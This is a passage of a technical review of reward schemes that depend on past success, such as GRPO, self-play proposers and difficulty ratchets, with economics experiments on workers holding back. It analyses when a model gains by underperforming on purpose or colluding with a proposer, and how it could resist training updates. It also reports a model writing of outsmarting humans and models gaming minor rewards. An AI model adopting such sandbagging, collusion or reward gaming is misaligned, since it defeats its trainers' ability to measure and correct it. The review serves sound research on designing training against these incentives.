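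On six mathematics benchmarks, the version of DIVER that combines both measures raised the average score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 40.7 to 43.1, compared with similar training without the bonus. On the 2025 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, the chance that at least one of 32 answers was correct rose from 42.2% to 48.9%, the equivalent of two more problems. Measuring diversity over only the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens gave worse results than using the whole answer.

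The comparison model trained without the bonus wrote more varied answers than DIVER by both measures, so more variety alone can't explain the improvement. Its textual diversity was 0.805, compared with 0.702 for DIVER. Hu and colleagues observe that this model's randomness rose too far late in training.

Even with the rule about correct answers, a model could earn the bonus through superficial changes, such as rewording a solution or adding a trivial formula. Hu and colleagues compared their two measures with similarity scores from neural networks, which are less sensitive to wording. Across four training methods, those that produced more varied wording and formulas also produced answers that differed more by these scores. DIVER fits this pattern. If its model had learned only to reword its answers, they should have scored as unusually similar for how much their text varied. Four methods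 are too few to settle whether the model games the bonus, and the comparison could miss a trick that also lowers the similarity scores.

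## Targets and task difficulty set from past performance

Employers and planners often set the next target partly from the last result. A factory that beats its target this year gets a higher one next year, so its managers have a reason not to beat it by much. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* describes it as one of the earliest problems in modern incentive theory, prominent in discussions of Soviet planning. Some training programs similarly make tasks harder once an agent succeeds often enough. The human case is a useful guide to these programs because economists have measured how often people exploit such a rule and what makes them stop.

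### How much a moving target weakens an incentive

*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models an enterprise that chooses its output over many periods while a feedback rule adjusts its target. In a simple version, a worker earns a bonus of b for each unit above the target, and the next target rises by a fraction κ of the current excess. With κ = 0.5, a worker who beats a target of 100 by 10 faces a target of 105 in the next period.

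Suppose the worker produces one extra unit today and leaves all later output unchanged. The extra unit earns b today and raises tomorrow's target by κ, which costs bκ tomorrow. Tomorrow's smaller excess then slows the next increase, so the target is κ(1 − κ) higher in the period after that, then κ(1 − κ)², and so on. If β is the worker's discount factor per period, the extra unit is worth

b − bβκ[1 + β(1 − κ) + β²(1 − κ)² + …] = b(1 − β) / (1 − β(1 − κ)).

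With β = 0.9 and κ = 0.5, the far-sighted worker's incentive is about 0.18b, while a worker who ignores the future keeps the full incentive of b. If the cost of effort rises with its square, the far-sighted worker makes only about 18% as much effort as the other.

A small κ works like a long window. With κ = 0.1, the target adjusts slowly and the incentive recovers to about 0.53b. But a worker who values the future as much as the present (β = 1) has no incentive at any κ, because later increases in the target add up to exactly one unit and cancel the whole gain.

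If output stays constant, the target eventually catches up and the bonus falls to zero, so the myopic worker ends up working hard for no bonus. If the planner wants output, the myopic worker is behaving as intended, and the far-sighted worker who holds back is gaming the target.

Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, point out that Weitzman takes the bonus scheme as given. They start from the fact that a firm usually knows more than the planner about what it can produce, so the planner learns from the firm's output. Models of this kind assume that the planner can't commit to ignoring what it learns. The designer of a training program could make that commitment, since the code fixes the rule in advance. But if the rule raises the target as performance improves, the learner still has an incentive to hold back.

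### What people do under such a rule

Accounts of workers holding back date from at least the 1930s. The sociologist Stanley Mathewson collected one in which pieceworkers at a tyre plant raised their earnings to $12 a day and the company cut the piece rate. Afterwards they deliberately kept their earnings at $7. Such accounts don't show how much the workers could have produced, so economists turned to laboratory experiments.

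In Charness, Kuhn and Villeval's *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2010), students played the firms, which rented out a food stand, and the able workers, who ran it. A computer played the less able workers, who made up two thirds of the workforce. In the first stage the rental fee was low, and an able worker earned 35 from high output or 22.5 from low output. The firm saw the output but not the worker's ability, then chose a low or high fee for a second stage that lasted twice as long. An able worker who produced high output in the second stage earned 70 under the low fee and 34 under the high one.

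An able worker could therefore expect a total of 35 + 34 = 69 by revealing this ability and 22.5 + 70 = 92.5 by hiding it. Able workers chose high output 92.9% of the time when the game had only one stage, but 37.9% of the time when a second stage followed. Not all of the 14 able workers were far-sighted, since four always chose high output. Nine rarely did, and one seemed to choose at random.

Two more versions of the experiment added competition by letting each worker choose between two firms or each firm choose between two workers.

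| | One firm per worker | Two firms per worker | Two workers per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able workers choosing high output in stage one | 37.9% | 100% | 88.4% |
| Firms offering the high fee after high output | 92.5% | 30.0% | 93.8% |
| Firms offering the high fee after low output | 11.9% | 4.7% | 46.1% |

With two firms per worker, a worker facing a high fee could move to the other firm, and almost always did. With two workers per firm, firms still charged more after high output, but holding back was no longer worthwhile, because a worker who did so might lose the job to the other worker, and firms charged the high fee almost half the time even after low output.

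Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, paid participants to do real work, stuffing envelopes for a university alumni association in two ten-minute periods. In the baseline group, the rate stayed at 20 cents per envelope, and participants completed an average of 34.6 envelopes in the first period. A second group also started at 20 cents, but knew that anyone who completed more than 29 envelopes in the first period would get only 10 cents per envelope in the second. This group averaged 29.4 in the first period.

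The difference arose because workers could earn more by holding back. Under the new rule, a worker with the baseline group's median output, 34 envelopes in the first period and 44.5 in the second, would earn $11.25 by working normally and $14.70 by stopping at 29 in the first period. In the group that faced the cut, 36% of participants stopped at 28 or 29 envelopes, compared with 2% in the baseline group. Holding back also seems to have made participants slower later, probably because they had practised less.

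Cardella and Depew then tested a collective rule in groups of seven, under which everyone's rate fell if at least four members exceeded 29. Average output returned to 33.5, close to the baseline, because each participant could hope that others would hold back. Letting the groups talk for three minutes beforehand brought back some of the restriction. Average output fell to 31.7, and 37% of participants stopped at 28 or 29. The lower average alone is weak evidence of restriction, but the cluster just below the limit is hard to explain otherwise.

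A window that covers a group therefore protects against gaming only while its members act separately. If copies of one language model reasoned about the rule in the same way, they might all hold back without communicating.

### When people miss the incentive

In both experiments, participants knew the rule and could work out its consequences in a few lines. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) studied a warehouse pay scheme that was harder to understand. Workers earned a bonus based on their speed relative to a target rate, and for a randomly chosen group of new employees, working faster now would raise later targets. The experiment covered 1,294 people. The paper's model predicted that fully rational workers would reduce their effort by at least 5.5%. The actual reduction was 0.1% and not statistically significant.

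The workers did care about money, since their effort had risen by 12.5% when the firm first added bonuses with fixed targets to hourly pay. A second experiment, with 1,447 workers, ran for ten months to give them more time to learn. Effort fell by 1.0%, still far less than the model predicted for rational workers.

Abeler and colleagues then gave warehouse workers an online task with either the same scheme or a simpler one. Workers held back much more under the simple scheme, by close to the amount the model predicted for rational workers. When asked to describe the best strategy, 44% of workers under the simple scheme mentioned the effect on future pay, compared with 19% under the complex one. Under both schemes, workers who scored low on a test of resisting a tempting first answer were less likely to notice this effect. Those who recognised the incentive online also responded more to it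 in the warehouse.

Most of these workers behaved like myopic learners, which benefited the firm. Under the study's assumptions, the workers could also be better off than if everyone had understood the scheme and the firm had redesigned it in response. But complexity is an unreliable safeguard, because anyone who understands the scheme can still game it.

Other evidence from workplaces is mixed. Cardella and Depew cite a field experiment at a tree-planting firm, where workers planted less during a trial period if low output could bring a higher piece rate later. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) used survey data from 2011 to 2019 to study senior managers. Targets rose after good performance, but the study did not find the weaker incentives that the ratchet effect predicts. It also showed that tests used in earlier research can detect a ratchet effect where none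 exists. A target that rises with performance therefore does not by itself show that anyone is gaming it.

Job rotation is the remedy for people that has the closest counterpart in machine learning. Charness and colleagues cite theoretical work in which an employer commits to moving workers between jobs. A worker who will soon leave a job has less reason to keep the job's target low, provided that the information hidden from the employer is about the job and not the worker's general ability. Context swapping similarly moves a learner away from the record it has just created.

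### Rewards for learning progress

In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a learner for improvements in its predictor instead of for prediction errors, so that it would not keep earning reward by watching unpredictable noise, such as television static. This reward also fades once the predictor has mastered something.

*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a method for choosing a robot's actions. The program divides the robot's experiences into regions. For each region, the training statistic is the difference between the prediction error in a recent window and the error in a window a fixed number of steps earlier. The robot then favours actions in the region where it expects the error to fall fastest.

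Such a reward seems to invite a learner to fail first and improve later. Let e₀, e₁ and so on be successive measurements of the error, and let each reward be the latest fall, eₜ₋₁ − eₜ. Over T measurements the rewards add up to

(e₀ − e₁) + (e₁ − e₂) + … + (e_T₋₁ − e_T) = e₀ − e_T.

This is another telescoping sum, so a learner gains nothing by getting worse and then recovering. If its error rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and falls back again, it loses 0.6 in reward and then regains it. With discounting it loses a little overall, because the later gain is discounted more.

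Two details can undermine this protection. One is that the learner loses no reward for doing badly on the first measurement, because there is no earlier one to compare it with. A learner that could start with an error of 0.5 and eventually reach 0.2 would earn 0.3 if it tried its best throughout, but 0.7 if it deliberately started with an error of 0.9. The designer can prevent this by measuring the learner before it has any reason to hold back, or by not rewarding the improvement over the first measurement.

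Whether a learner can game a reward for progress also depends on how the reward treats losses. If the program rewards improvement but does not penalize decline, the learner earns 0.6 each time its performance rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and falls back. If the program rewards the absolute change, the learner earns 1.2 per cycle. *Teacher–Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen et al., 2017) uses the absolute change to choose training tasks, so that a student network returns to tasks it has begun to forget.

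In that scheme, however, the teacher program receives the reward for progress, while the student trains on its ordinary task reward. A student that failed on purpose would lose reward and gain nothing. The robot's case is similar because its predictor fits the data as well as it can and receives no curiosity reward. The robot's action policy does receive that reward, and could in principle steer the predictor through experiences that made it forget something, then collect the reward for relearning it. This would work only if the policy were not penalized when the predictor got worse, and if it planned over the whole cycle of forgetting and relearning.

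### Difficulty that rises after success

A training program can raise the difficulty whenever performance passes a threshold, instead of rewarding improvement. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) used this method to train a robot hand in simulations whose physical properties, such as the size of the cube, varied within set ranges. If the hand performed well enough at the edge of a range, the program widened the range, and if performance there fell below a lower threshold, the program narrowed it.

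Raising task difficulty in response to success can create a ratchet effect, in which a learner rewarded for success gets more reward by holding back. Suppose each success gives a reward of 1, and the learner moves to the next level when its recent success rate reaches 80%. At the new level, its success rate drops to 50% and then rises with practice. A learner that always tries its best moves between 50% and 80%, and averages about 0.65 per episode if it improves steadily. A learner that fails just often enough to stay at 79% averages 0.79 per episode for as long as training lasts, and never moves to a harder task.

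When the window of past performance covers many episodes, an ordinary policy gradient does not teach an agent to fail deliberately to keep later episodes easy, because it never credits a failure with its effect on later episodes. But an outer loop that copied the agents with the highest raw success rates would favour those that had stayed on easy levels.

The designer can weaken the incentive by giving larger rewards for harder tasks. In the example, the reward per success would have to rise by at least 22% with each level, since 0.79/0.65 is about 1.22. Ranking agents on a fixed set of test tasks would also keep the outer loop from rewarding easy assignments.

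The threshold can also control which reward the agent gets. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe that a detailed reward for partial progress can help a weak learner, while a reward closer to the real task works better later. Their method copies the learner at several points in training, trains each copy briefly under a different candidate reward, and compares the copies on a common measure of success. The comparisons were unreliable while the learner was weak and became informative as it improved.

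On a difficult simulated robot-arm task, training on the task reward from the start gave a peak success score of 0.215 and a final score of 0.022. Switching to the task reward after a short warm-up on the detailed reward gave 0.389 and 0.163, averaged over eight random seeds. A warm-up twice as long gave 0.233 and 0.089. Results varied so much between seeds that Wu and colleagues make no general claim for the schedule.

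A far-sighted agent might want to delay such a switch, because the early reward can be much easier to collect. In this test the switch came at a fixed point, so the agent could not delay it. If the switch instead came when the live success rate passed a threshold, the agent could keep the easy reward by failing on purpose. Using a common measure of success to choose the reward keeps the size of the early reward from biasing the comparison, but it would not stop an agent from deliberately performing badly.

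### Models that set tasks for a solver

Some recent schemes for language models replace the fixed sequence of levels with a second model, the proposer, which writes tasks for a solver to attempt. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate, p. These schemes aim to produce useful problems without human-written training data. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the solver has little to learn from the task.

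*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has a proposer set tasks about short computer programs for a solver. The solver must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Running the code checks the answer. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate on the task, but earns nothing if p is 0 or 1. Both roles are also penalized for badly formatted answers.

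*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer a reward of 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, where p is the solver's success rate, so the reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. It can't check answers by running code, so it counts an answer as correct if it matches the solver's most common answer. It also reduces the proposer's reward for questions that resemble others in the batch.

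The two formulas create different incentives for a solver that cares about the proposer's pay. The table leaves out the additional penalties.

| Solver's success rate | Solver earns | Proposer earns under 1 − p | Total | Proposer earns under 1 − 2\|p − 1/2\| | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

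Under 1 − p, the proposer gains whatever reward the solver loses, so the pair gains nothing when the solver fails on purpose. Because of the rule for extreme rates, deliberate failure even lowers the pair's expected total slightly. If the program estimates p from n attempts and the solver's true chance of success is q, that total is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which rises with q. Under the second formula, a solver that could succeed 90% of the time would raise the pair's total from 1.1 to 1.5 by failing on purpose until its rate fell to 50%. This would be collusion, because the solver would give up some of its own reward to increase the proposer's.

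These totals give equal weight to the proposer's reward and the solver's average reward. If the proposer's reward has weight w, the pair's total under the second formula is p + 2w(1 − p) for success rates above one half, and failing on purpose helps only if w is greater than 1/2. If the proposer's reward is 1 − p instead, it helps only if w is greater than 1. A designer who has to add the two rewards can therefore remove the incentive to fail on purpose by giving the proposer's reward a small enough weight.

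Asymmetric self-play, an older method for robots and games introduced by Sukhbaatar and colleagues in 2017, has much the same balance as 1 − p. An agent called Alice performs a task that Bob must then repeat or undo. Bob loses reward in proportion to the time he takes, and Alice gains reward in proportion to how much longer he takes than she did. When Bob is slower than Alice, any extra time he takes adds as much to her reward as it subtracts from his, so he can't increase their total by taking longer.

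### Why separate updates leave collusion hidden

R-Zero starts the proposer and solver from the same model but trains them in turn as separate networks, and it never adds their rewards together. The solver is frozen while the proposer trains, and its answers are used only to set the proposer's reward. When the solver trains, its reward depends on its answers to questions the proposer has already written.

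When p is above one half, the pair's total reward under the R-Zero formula is 2 − p. The derivative of this total with respect to p is −1, with +1 coming from the solver's reward and −2 from the proposer's, as in the A/B example. The solver's update includes only the solver's own reward, so it trains the solver to succeed. The proposer's update can't teach the solver to fail either, because it doesn't change the solver's parameters.

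Absolute Zero uses one network for both roles, so they are less separate, but its updates still credit each role's outputs only with that role's reward. Training in one role may change behaviour in the other through the shared parameters, but the update doesn't specifically favour solver answers that help the proposer. This way of assigning rewards and the formula each separately protect against collusion.

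A designer could remove the protection that separate updates provide by training both roles on their combined reward, or by using an outer loop to select pairs by their total reward. A capable language model playing both roles might also identify the joint incentive and deliberately act on it. The solver's updates would still train against this behavior unless the model controlled its own exploration, as in the work of Jang and colleagues.

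The solver faces a ratchet effect even without collusion. An ideal proposer under the R-Zero formula would adjust question difficulty until the solver succeeded half the time, whatever the solver's ability. A strong solver would get hard questions and one that held back would get easy questions, so both would average 0.5. A far-sighted solver would therefore gain nothing lasting by improving, just as a perfectly patient worker gains nothing from output above Weitzman's target. A myopic solver keeps improving because correct answers still earn more reward than wrong ones on each set of questions.

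### What goes wrong without collusion

The proposer can game its reward on its own by writing tasks that the solver can only guess at. Suppose a program scrambles a number through a long calculation and outputs one bit of the result. A solver that can't follow the calculation will guess correctly about half the time. The proposer then earns about 0.5 under 1 − p and close to 1 under the R-Zero formula, although the solver learns little from guessing. This is the noisy TV problem with a calculation too long for the solver to follow in place of true randomness.

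Giving zero for complete failure limits the incentive to propose almost impossible tasks, which the formula 1 − p would otherwise favour. With eight attempts per task, the proposer's expected reward is 1 − q − (1 − q)⁸, where q is again the true chance of success. This is highest when q is about 0.26. When q is 0.01, it is only about 0.07, because all eight attempts usually fail.

Neither of the 2025 papers reports a solver that learned to fail for the proposer's benefit, though both describe more ordinary problems. Zhao and colleagues tried to increase difficulty by having the proposer build new programs out of earlier ones, but the model often just returned the earlier program's output, which satisfied the instruction without making the task harder.

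"Absolute Zero" also reports a worrying passage in the reasoning of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. While proposing a task, the model wrote of wanting to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. The passage fits the model's role as proposer, since the 1 − p formula gives more reward for tasks that the solver fails more often. A single transcript is poor evidence of any wider aim, and this one contains no attempt to cooperate with the solver.

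The main failure in R-Zero was that the answers used for training became less accurate. As the questions became harder over three rounds, the share of the solver's most common answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%. A solver that isn't gaming its reward will produce this decline when it gets questions it can't answer reliably. The proposer's reward did not fall with accuracy, because it depends on how often the solver gives the same answer to a question, and a solver can give the same wrong answer half the time.

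## Rewards scaled by the success rate of a group of answers

A model's success rate can also rescale its reward. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times, and the training program scores each answer against the others. GRPO's window is very short, covering only the answers to one question in one training step. Yang and colleagues name GRPO and PPO as the dominant methods in current language-model training.

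### A group of eight answers

Suppose a checker gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. (Some schemes replace the checker with agreement among the answers.) The program subtracts the group's mean reward, μ, and divides by its standard deviation, σ, which measures how much the rewards vary:

A = (R − μ) / σ.

The result, A, is the answer's advantage. The update makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The advantages for a group of eight answers are as follows.

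| Correct answers | μ | σ | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting a mean does not change what the model learns to do. Like the previous action in Krueger's game, a number b that doesn't depend on the answer adds nothing to the update on average. Its average contribution is b · E[∇log π], which is b times the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, and that gradient is zero because the sum is always 1. The group's mean μ depends slightly on the answer, because the answer's reward R is one of the eight averaged. But R − μ is exactly 7/8 of the difference between R and the average of the other seven rewards, and that average doesn't depend on the answer. The update therefore has the right direction on average and is one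 eighth smaller for every question, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the general derivation.

Dividing by σ changes the objective because σ differs between questions. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with large groups, the model maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p, where p is the success rate on a question. An improvement in p then has a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.05 or 0.95.

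Suppose one update could raise success on a question from 50% to 52%, and another could raise success on a different question from 95% to 96%. The first adds more correct answers, but with the division, the second counts for slightly more (4.6 against 4). The model still does best by solving every question, so the division creates no incentive to fail. It only changes which questions the model improves on when it can't improve on all of them.

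### Why GRPO needs a myopic learner

The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so a far-sighted learner that tried to maximise its average advantage would have no reason to prefer one policy to another. If the model gets better at a question, the mean rises and each correct answer gets a smaller advantage. In the two-part derivative from the opening section, a small rise in p contributes +1/σ through the direct part and −1/σ through the mean, and these cancel.

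GRPO works because its update treats the group's mean and standard deviation as fixed, ignoring how changes to the learner would shift them. The designer wants the learner to be myopic in this way, because the real goal is more raw reward, which this update pushes towards.

The group gives a model some control over how much it learns. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the question produces no update, so a model could resist training by making its answers all right or all wrong. Such groups also often occur by accident. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's known success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. Another method, DAPO, discards these groups and samples replacements.

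### The criticism of dividing by the deviation

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the division gives too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. It also criticises GRPO for dividing each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 then receives −1/500 per token if it has 500 tokens, but only −1/5,000 if it has 5,000. This pushes the model to make its wrong answers longer and its right answers shorter.

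Their fix, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions and keeps the subtraction of the mean. In a comparison on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, answers under GRPO kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. This is good evidence about length, but it doesn't show how much harm dividing by the standard deviation does by itself, because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once.

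Bay and Yearick proved that a group's update in GRPO equals σ, the standard deviation of its rewards, times the contrast between its right and wrong answers. For the same contrast, an even split therefore gives an update about 1.5 times as large as a seven-to-one split. Without the division by σ, the ratio is about 2.3, so GRPO still learns most from contested questions, though by a smaller margin. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, concludes instead that GRPO responds most strongly to questions that are almost decided and only weakly to contested ones. It explains this difficulty bias with a group that splits seven to one, whose small standard deviation inflates the advantages. Its conclusion is true of the lone wrong answer, which has an advantage of −2.65, but not of the group as a whole.

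The size of the bias depends on group size. For the same mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that with very large groups, the division would raise the share of the update devoted to questions with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because many groups on these questions are unanimous and contribute nothing to the update.

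The extra weight can also be useful. In the simulation, GRPO raised success on the hardest quarter of the 6,000 questions to 99%, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO. Part of this gap may come from larger steps, since σ is never above one half and dividing by it at least doubles every update. Each question also had its own single-parameter policy, so improving on one could not reduce success on another.

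*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses another distortion, which small groups cause. In groups with both correct and incorrect answers, correct answers to hard questions get too little credit and correct answers to very easy questions get too much. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, the exact advantage of a correct answer is √(0.95/0.05), or 4.4, but no answer in a group of eight can get more than 2.65. If it solves a question 95% of the time, the exact advantage is 0.23, but a correct answer in a mixed group of eight gets at least 0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this bias. The update that only subtracts the mean is right on average when unanimous groups are also counted.

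### When the division magnifies a minor reward

The division has a more serious effect when the reward includes a small extra term. Suppose four attempts all fail and earn small bonuses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. After the division, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Making the bonuses ten times smaller would not change the advantages, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. The small diversity bonus in DIVER was amplified in the same way when every answer in a group was correct.

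*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how badly this can go. Wang trained Qwen models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success. At each step, the model also predicted its next observation and earned 0.1 times the improvement in accuracy since the previous step. These small rewards telescope to at most 0.1 over an episode, so by the usual reasoning about reward shaping they should be almost harmless.

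On these tasks, every run that kept both the prediction reward and the standard division collapsed. The models ended up predicting their observations perfectly, using all 50 steps and completing no tasks. The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate fell to 1% or less whether the prediction reward's weight was 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Success near the end of training |
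|---|---|
| Standard division, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Standard division, prediction reward | 1.0% |
| The same, but without groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| Mean subtraction only, prediction reward | 51.6% |
| Mean subtraction only, no prediction reward | 52.6% |

When every attempt in a group fails, only the minor rewards distinguish them, and dividing by the deviation turns their small differences into full-sized updates. The model then moves towards predictable situations, fails more often and produces more groups in which the prediction reward determines the update. One collapsed model did not recover when Wang reduced the prediction reward to zero, and another did not recover when he stopped dividing by the deviation.

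Noise caused some of the damage. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random rewards of similar size, which the model could not influence, success fell to 23.4% but did not collapse. Full collapse seems to require a reward the model can learn to collect.

The model games the prediction reward, but it is less clear that it exploits the deviation. When attempts fail together, the deviation stays small and the prediction reward stays powerful. But the updates never credit an attempt for this effect, and a myopic learner would collapse in the same way. Nothing in the results suggests that the models failed in order to change the scale. Many of the comparisons use only one training run, but the collapse appeared at all three model sizes, and changing one setting prevented it.

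### A length charge that grows with the solve rate

A designer can also build the group's success rate into the reward directly. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens on trivial questions. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, try to prevent this with a charge for length that is higher on questions the model usually solves. With K answers to a question and a solve rate of p, each answer earns

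r = correct − β · length · max(p, 1/K).

"Correct" is 1 or 0, and the 1/K keeps a small charge in place even when every answer is wrong. (The paper defines the length term both as the answer's length and as a normalising constant, but only the first makes this a charge for length.)

They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on mathematics, using GRPO with β = 10⁻⁷. The table gives results for DeepScaleR-1.5B with every answer cut off at 4,096 tokens during evaluation.

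| Test | Accuracy before → after | Average tokens before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 81% → 80% | 2,326 → 646 |
| OlympiadBench | 47% → 51% | 3,309 → 2,107 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 22% → 24% | 3,906 → 2,254 |

Answers became much shorter with little or no loss of accuracy. The gains on the harder tests probably come partly from the trained model finishing before the cut-off more often. The trained model also adjusted the length of its answers more to difficulty, using 5.35 times as many tokens on hard questions as on easy ones, compared with 2.41 times before training.

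It is less clear that the solve rate caused this adjustment. At β = 10⁻⁷, even an answer of 16,384 tokens loses at most 0.0016, which is tiny compared with the reward of 1 for a correct answer. The length penalty probably had so much effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every answer in a group is correct, their rewards differ only through the penalty, and the division cancels both β and the solve rate p. Easy questions produce such groups more often, so the model would learn to answer them briefly even without the factor p.

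Results from R1-Alpha, an earlier method, support this explanation. Its length penalty applies only to correct answers and isn't weighted by the solve rate, yet its ratio of tokens on hard questions to tokens on easy ones was 4.57, not far below the other model's 5.35. The two models had different training data and settings, so a run with the same length penalty but without the factor p would be a better test.

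The same reasoning implies an unwanted effect on very hard questions. When every answer in a group is wrong, the length penalty is again the only difference between their rewards, and the division magnifies it. The model would then learn to write less on questions it has not yet solved, although Xiang and colleagues designed the penalty to let it keep working on those.

The shorter answers also differed in content. Their average length fell to 49% of what it had been, while phrases that signal checking fell to 34% of their earlier frequency and phrases that signal backtracking fell to 38%. This is a side effect of the pressure to be brief. The model would be gaming the solve rate only if it got questions wrong to reduce the penalty, and its steady accuracy gives no sign of that.

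### When failing on purpose pays

A formula that charges more for success might seem to reward failure. To find out when it does, suppose every answer has length L, and simplify the reward to correct − α·p·L, where α is the charge per token. The average reward in the group is

p − α·p·L = p(1 − αL).

If αL is below 1, the average rises with p and the model does best by solving as many questions as it can. It gains by failing on purpose only if αL is greater than 1.

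| Solve rate (p) | Average reward if αL = 0.5 | Average reward if αL = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | −0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even with αL = 2, a learner has a reason to fail only if it takes into account how an answer affects the rewards of the rest of the group. In a group of 16, one more correct answer raises p by 1/16, which lowers every answer's reward by 2/16, or 0.125. The correct answer also earns 1, so its own reward rises by 0.875. The other 15 answers lose a total of 1.875, so the group's total reward falls by 1. An update that credits each answer only with its own reward therefore still trains the model to be right. With GRPO, the penalty cancels out among answers of equal length, because it is the same for all of them and GRPO subtracts the mean.

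The threshold is lower if failed answers can be short. Suppose the model either solves a question in L tokens or gives up immediately, and let x be the fraction of answers in which it tries. The average reward is then x − αLx², which is highest at x = 1 when αL is at most 1/2. Above that, the model gets a higher average reward by sometimes giving up. At αL = 1, trying half the time earns 0.25 on average, and trying every time earns nothing. A myopic learner would still try every time whenever αL is below 1.

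The penalty that Xiang and colleagues used is far too small for this to matter. Its largest value, 0.0016, is about 1/300 of even the lower threshold. A designer who raised the penalty could keep it safe by keeping the penalty for the longest permitted answer below 1/2. A far-sighted model would also do better by writing shorter correct answers than by failing.

A penalty that switches off at a threshold is easier to exploit. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes Short-RL, a method that applies a length penalty only to correct answers and removes it if accuracy across the batch drops. Suppose the penalty averages 0.1 per answer, and a drop of two percentage points in accuracy is enough to remove it. A model optimizing for long-term reward would lose 0.02 per answer but gain 0.1 by failing just often enough to remove the penalty.

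### Discounting only when every attempt succeeds

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, tested a rule with this kind of switch. They trained Qwen models as agents on AppWorld, where a task might be to move one alarm and disable the others. Their method reruns the task's acceptance checks after every turn and rewards the agent for passing more of them. Because this progress is measured from the environment, the agent can't earn the reward merely by becoming more predictable, as Wang's models did.

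They compared several ways of discounting later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, each extra turn reduces the credit that earlier turns receive for eventual success by 5%, so a longer attempt earns less credit than a shorter one with the same result. One variant applied this discount only to groups in which all eight attempts succeeded. This variant resembles the solve-rate charge because it discourages long attempts only where the model already succeeds. The table gives the percentage of ordinary test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

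| Where discounting applies | 4B model | 9B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| Only groups where every attempt succeeds | 71.7 | 73.6 | 74.3 |
| Every group | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 |

At 4 billion parameters, selective discounting made almost no difference, and its results varied much more between runs. At 9 billion, it lowered completion by about 4.5 points. That drop is fairly large compared with the variation between runs, but each setting had only three runs.

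Before the program subtracts the mean credit of all turns in a group, the rule rewards an occasional failure. In a group of eight successful attempts of 20 turns each, the average credit per turn is 0.64 with discounting, ignoring the smaller rewards for progress. If one attempt fails, discounting stops for the whole group, the other seven receive full credit, and the average rises to 0.875. A far-sighted learner that maximised total credit before the subtraction would therefore fail once in each group. After the subtraction, the total is zero in both cases, so the failure no longer increases it.

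The lower completion rate is also better explained as a side effect of rewarding brevity than as an attempt to manipulate the group's success rate. An agent that failed on purpose to escape the discount would have no reason to shorten its attempts, but the 9-billion-parameter model did shorten them. On hard tasks, selective discounting reduced its average from 31.2 turns to 28.1 and its success rate from 19.4% to 15.4%. On easy tasks, its success rate fell only from 95.2% to 93.2%. The 4-billion-parameter model barely shortened its attempts, and its success rate barely changed. Ma and colleagues conclude that discounting removes turns that the harder tasks require.

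## Rewarding agreement with the model's own most common answer

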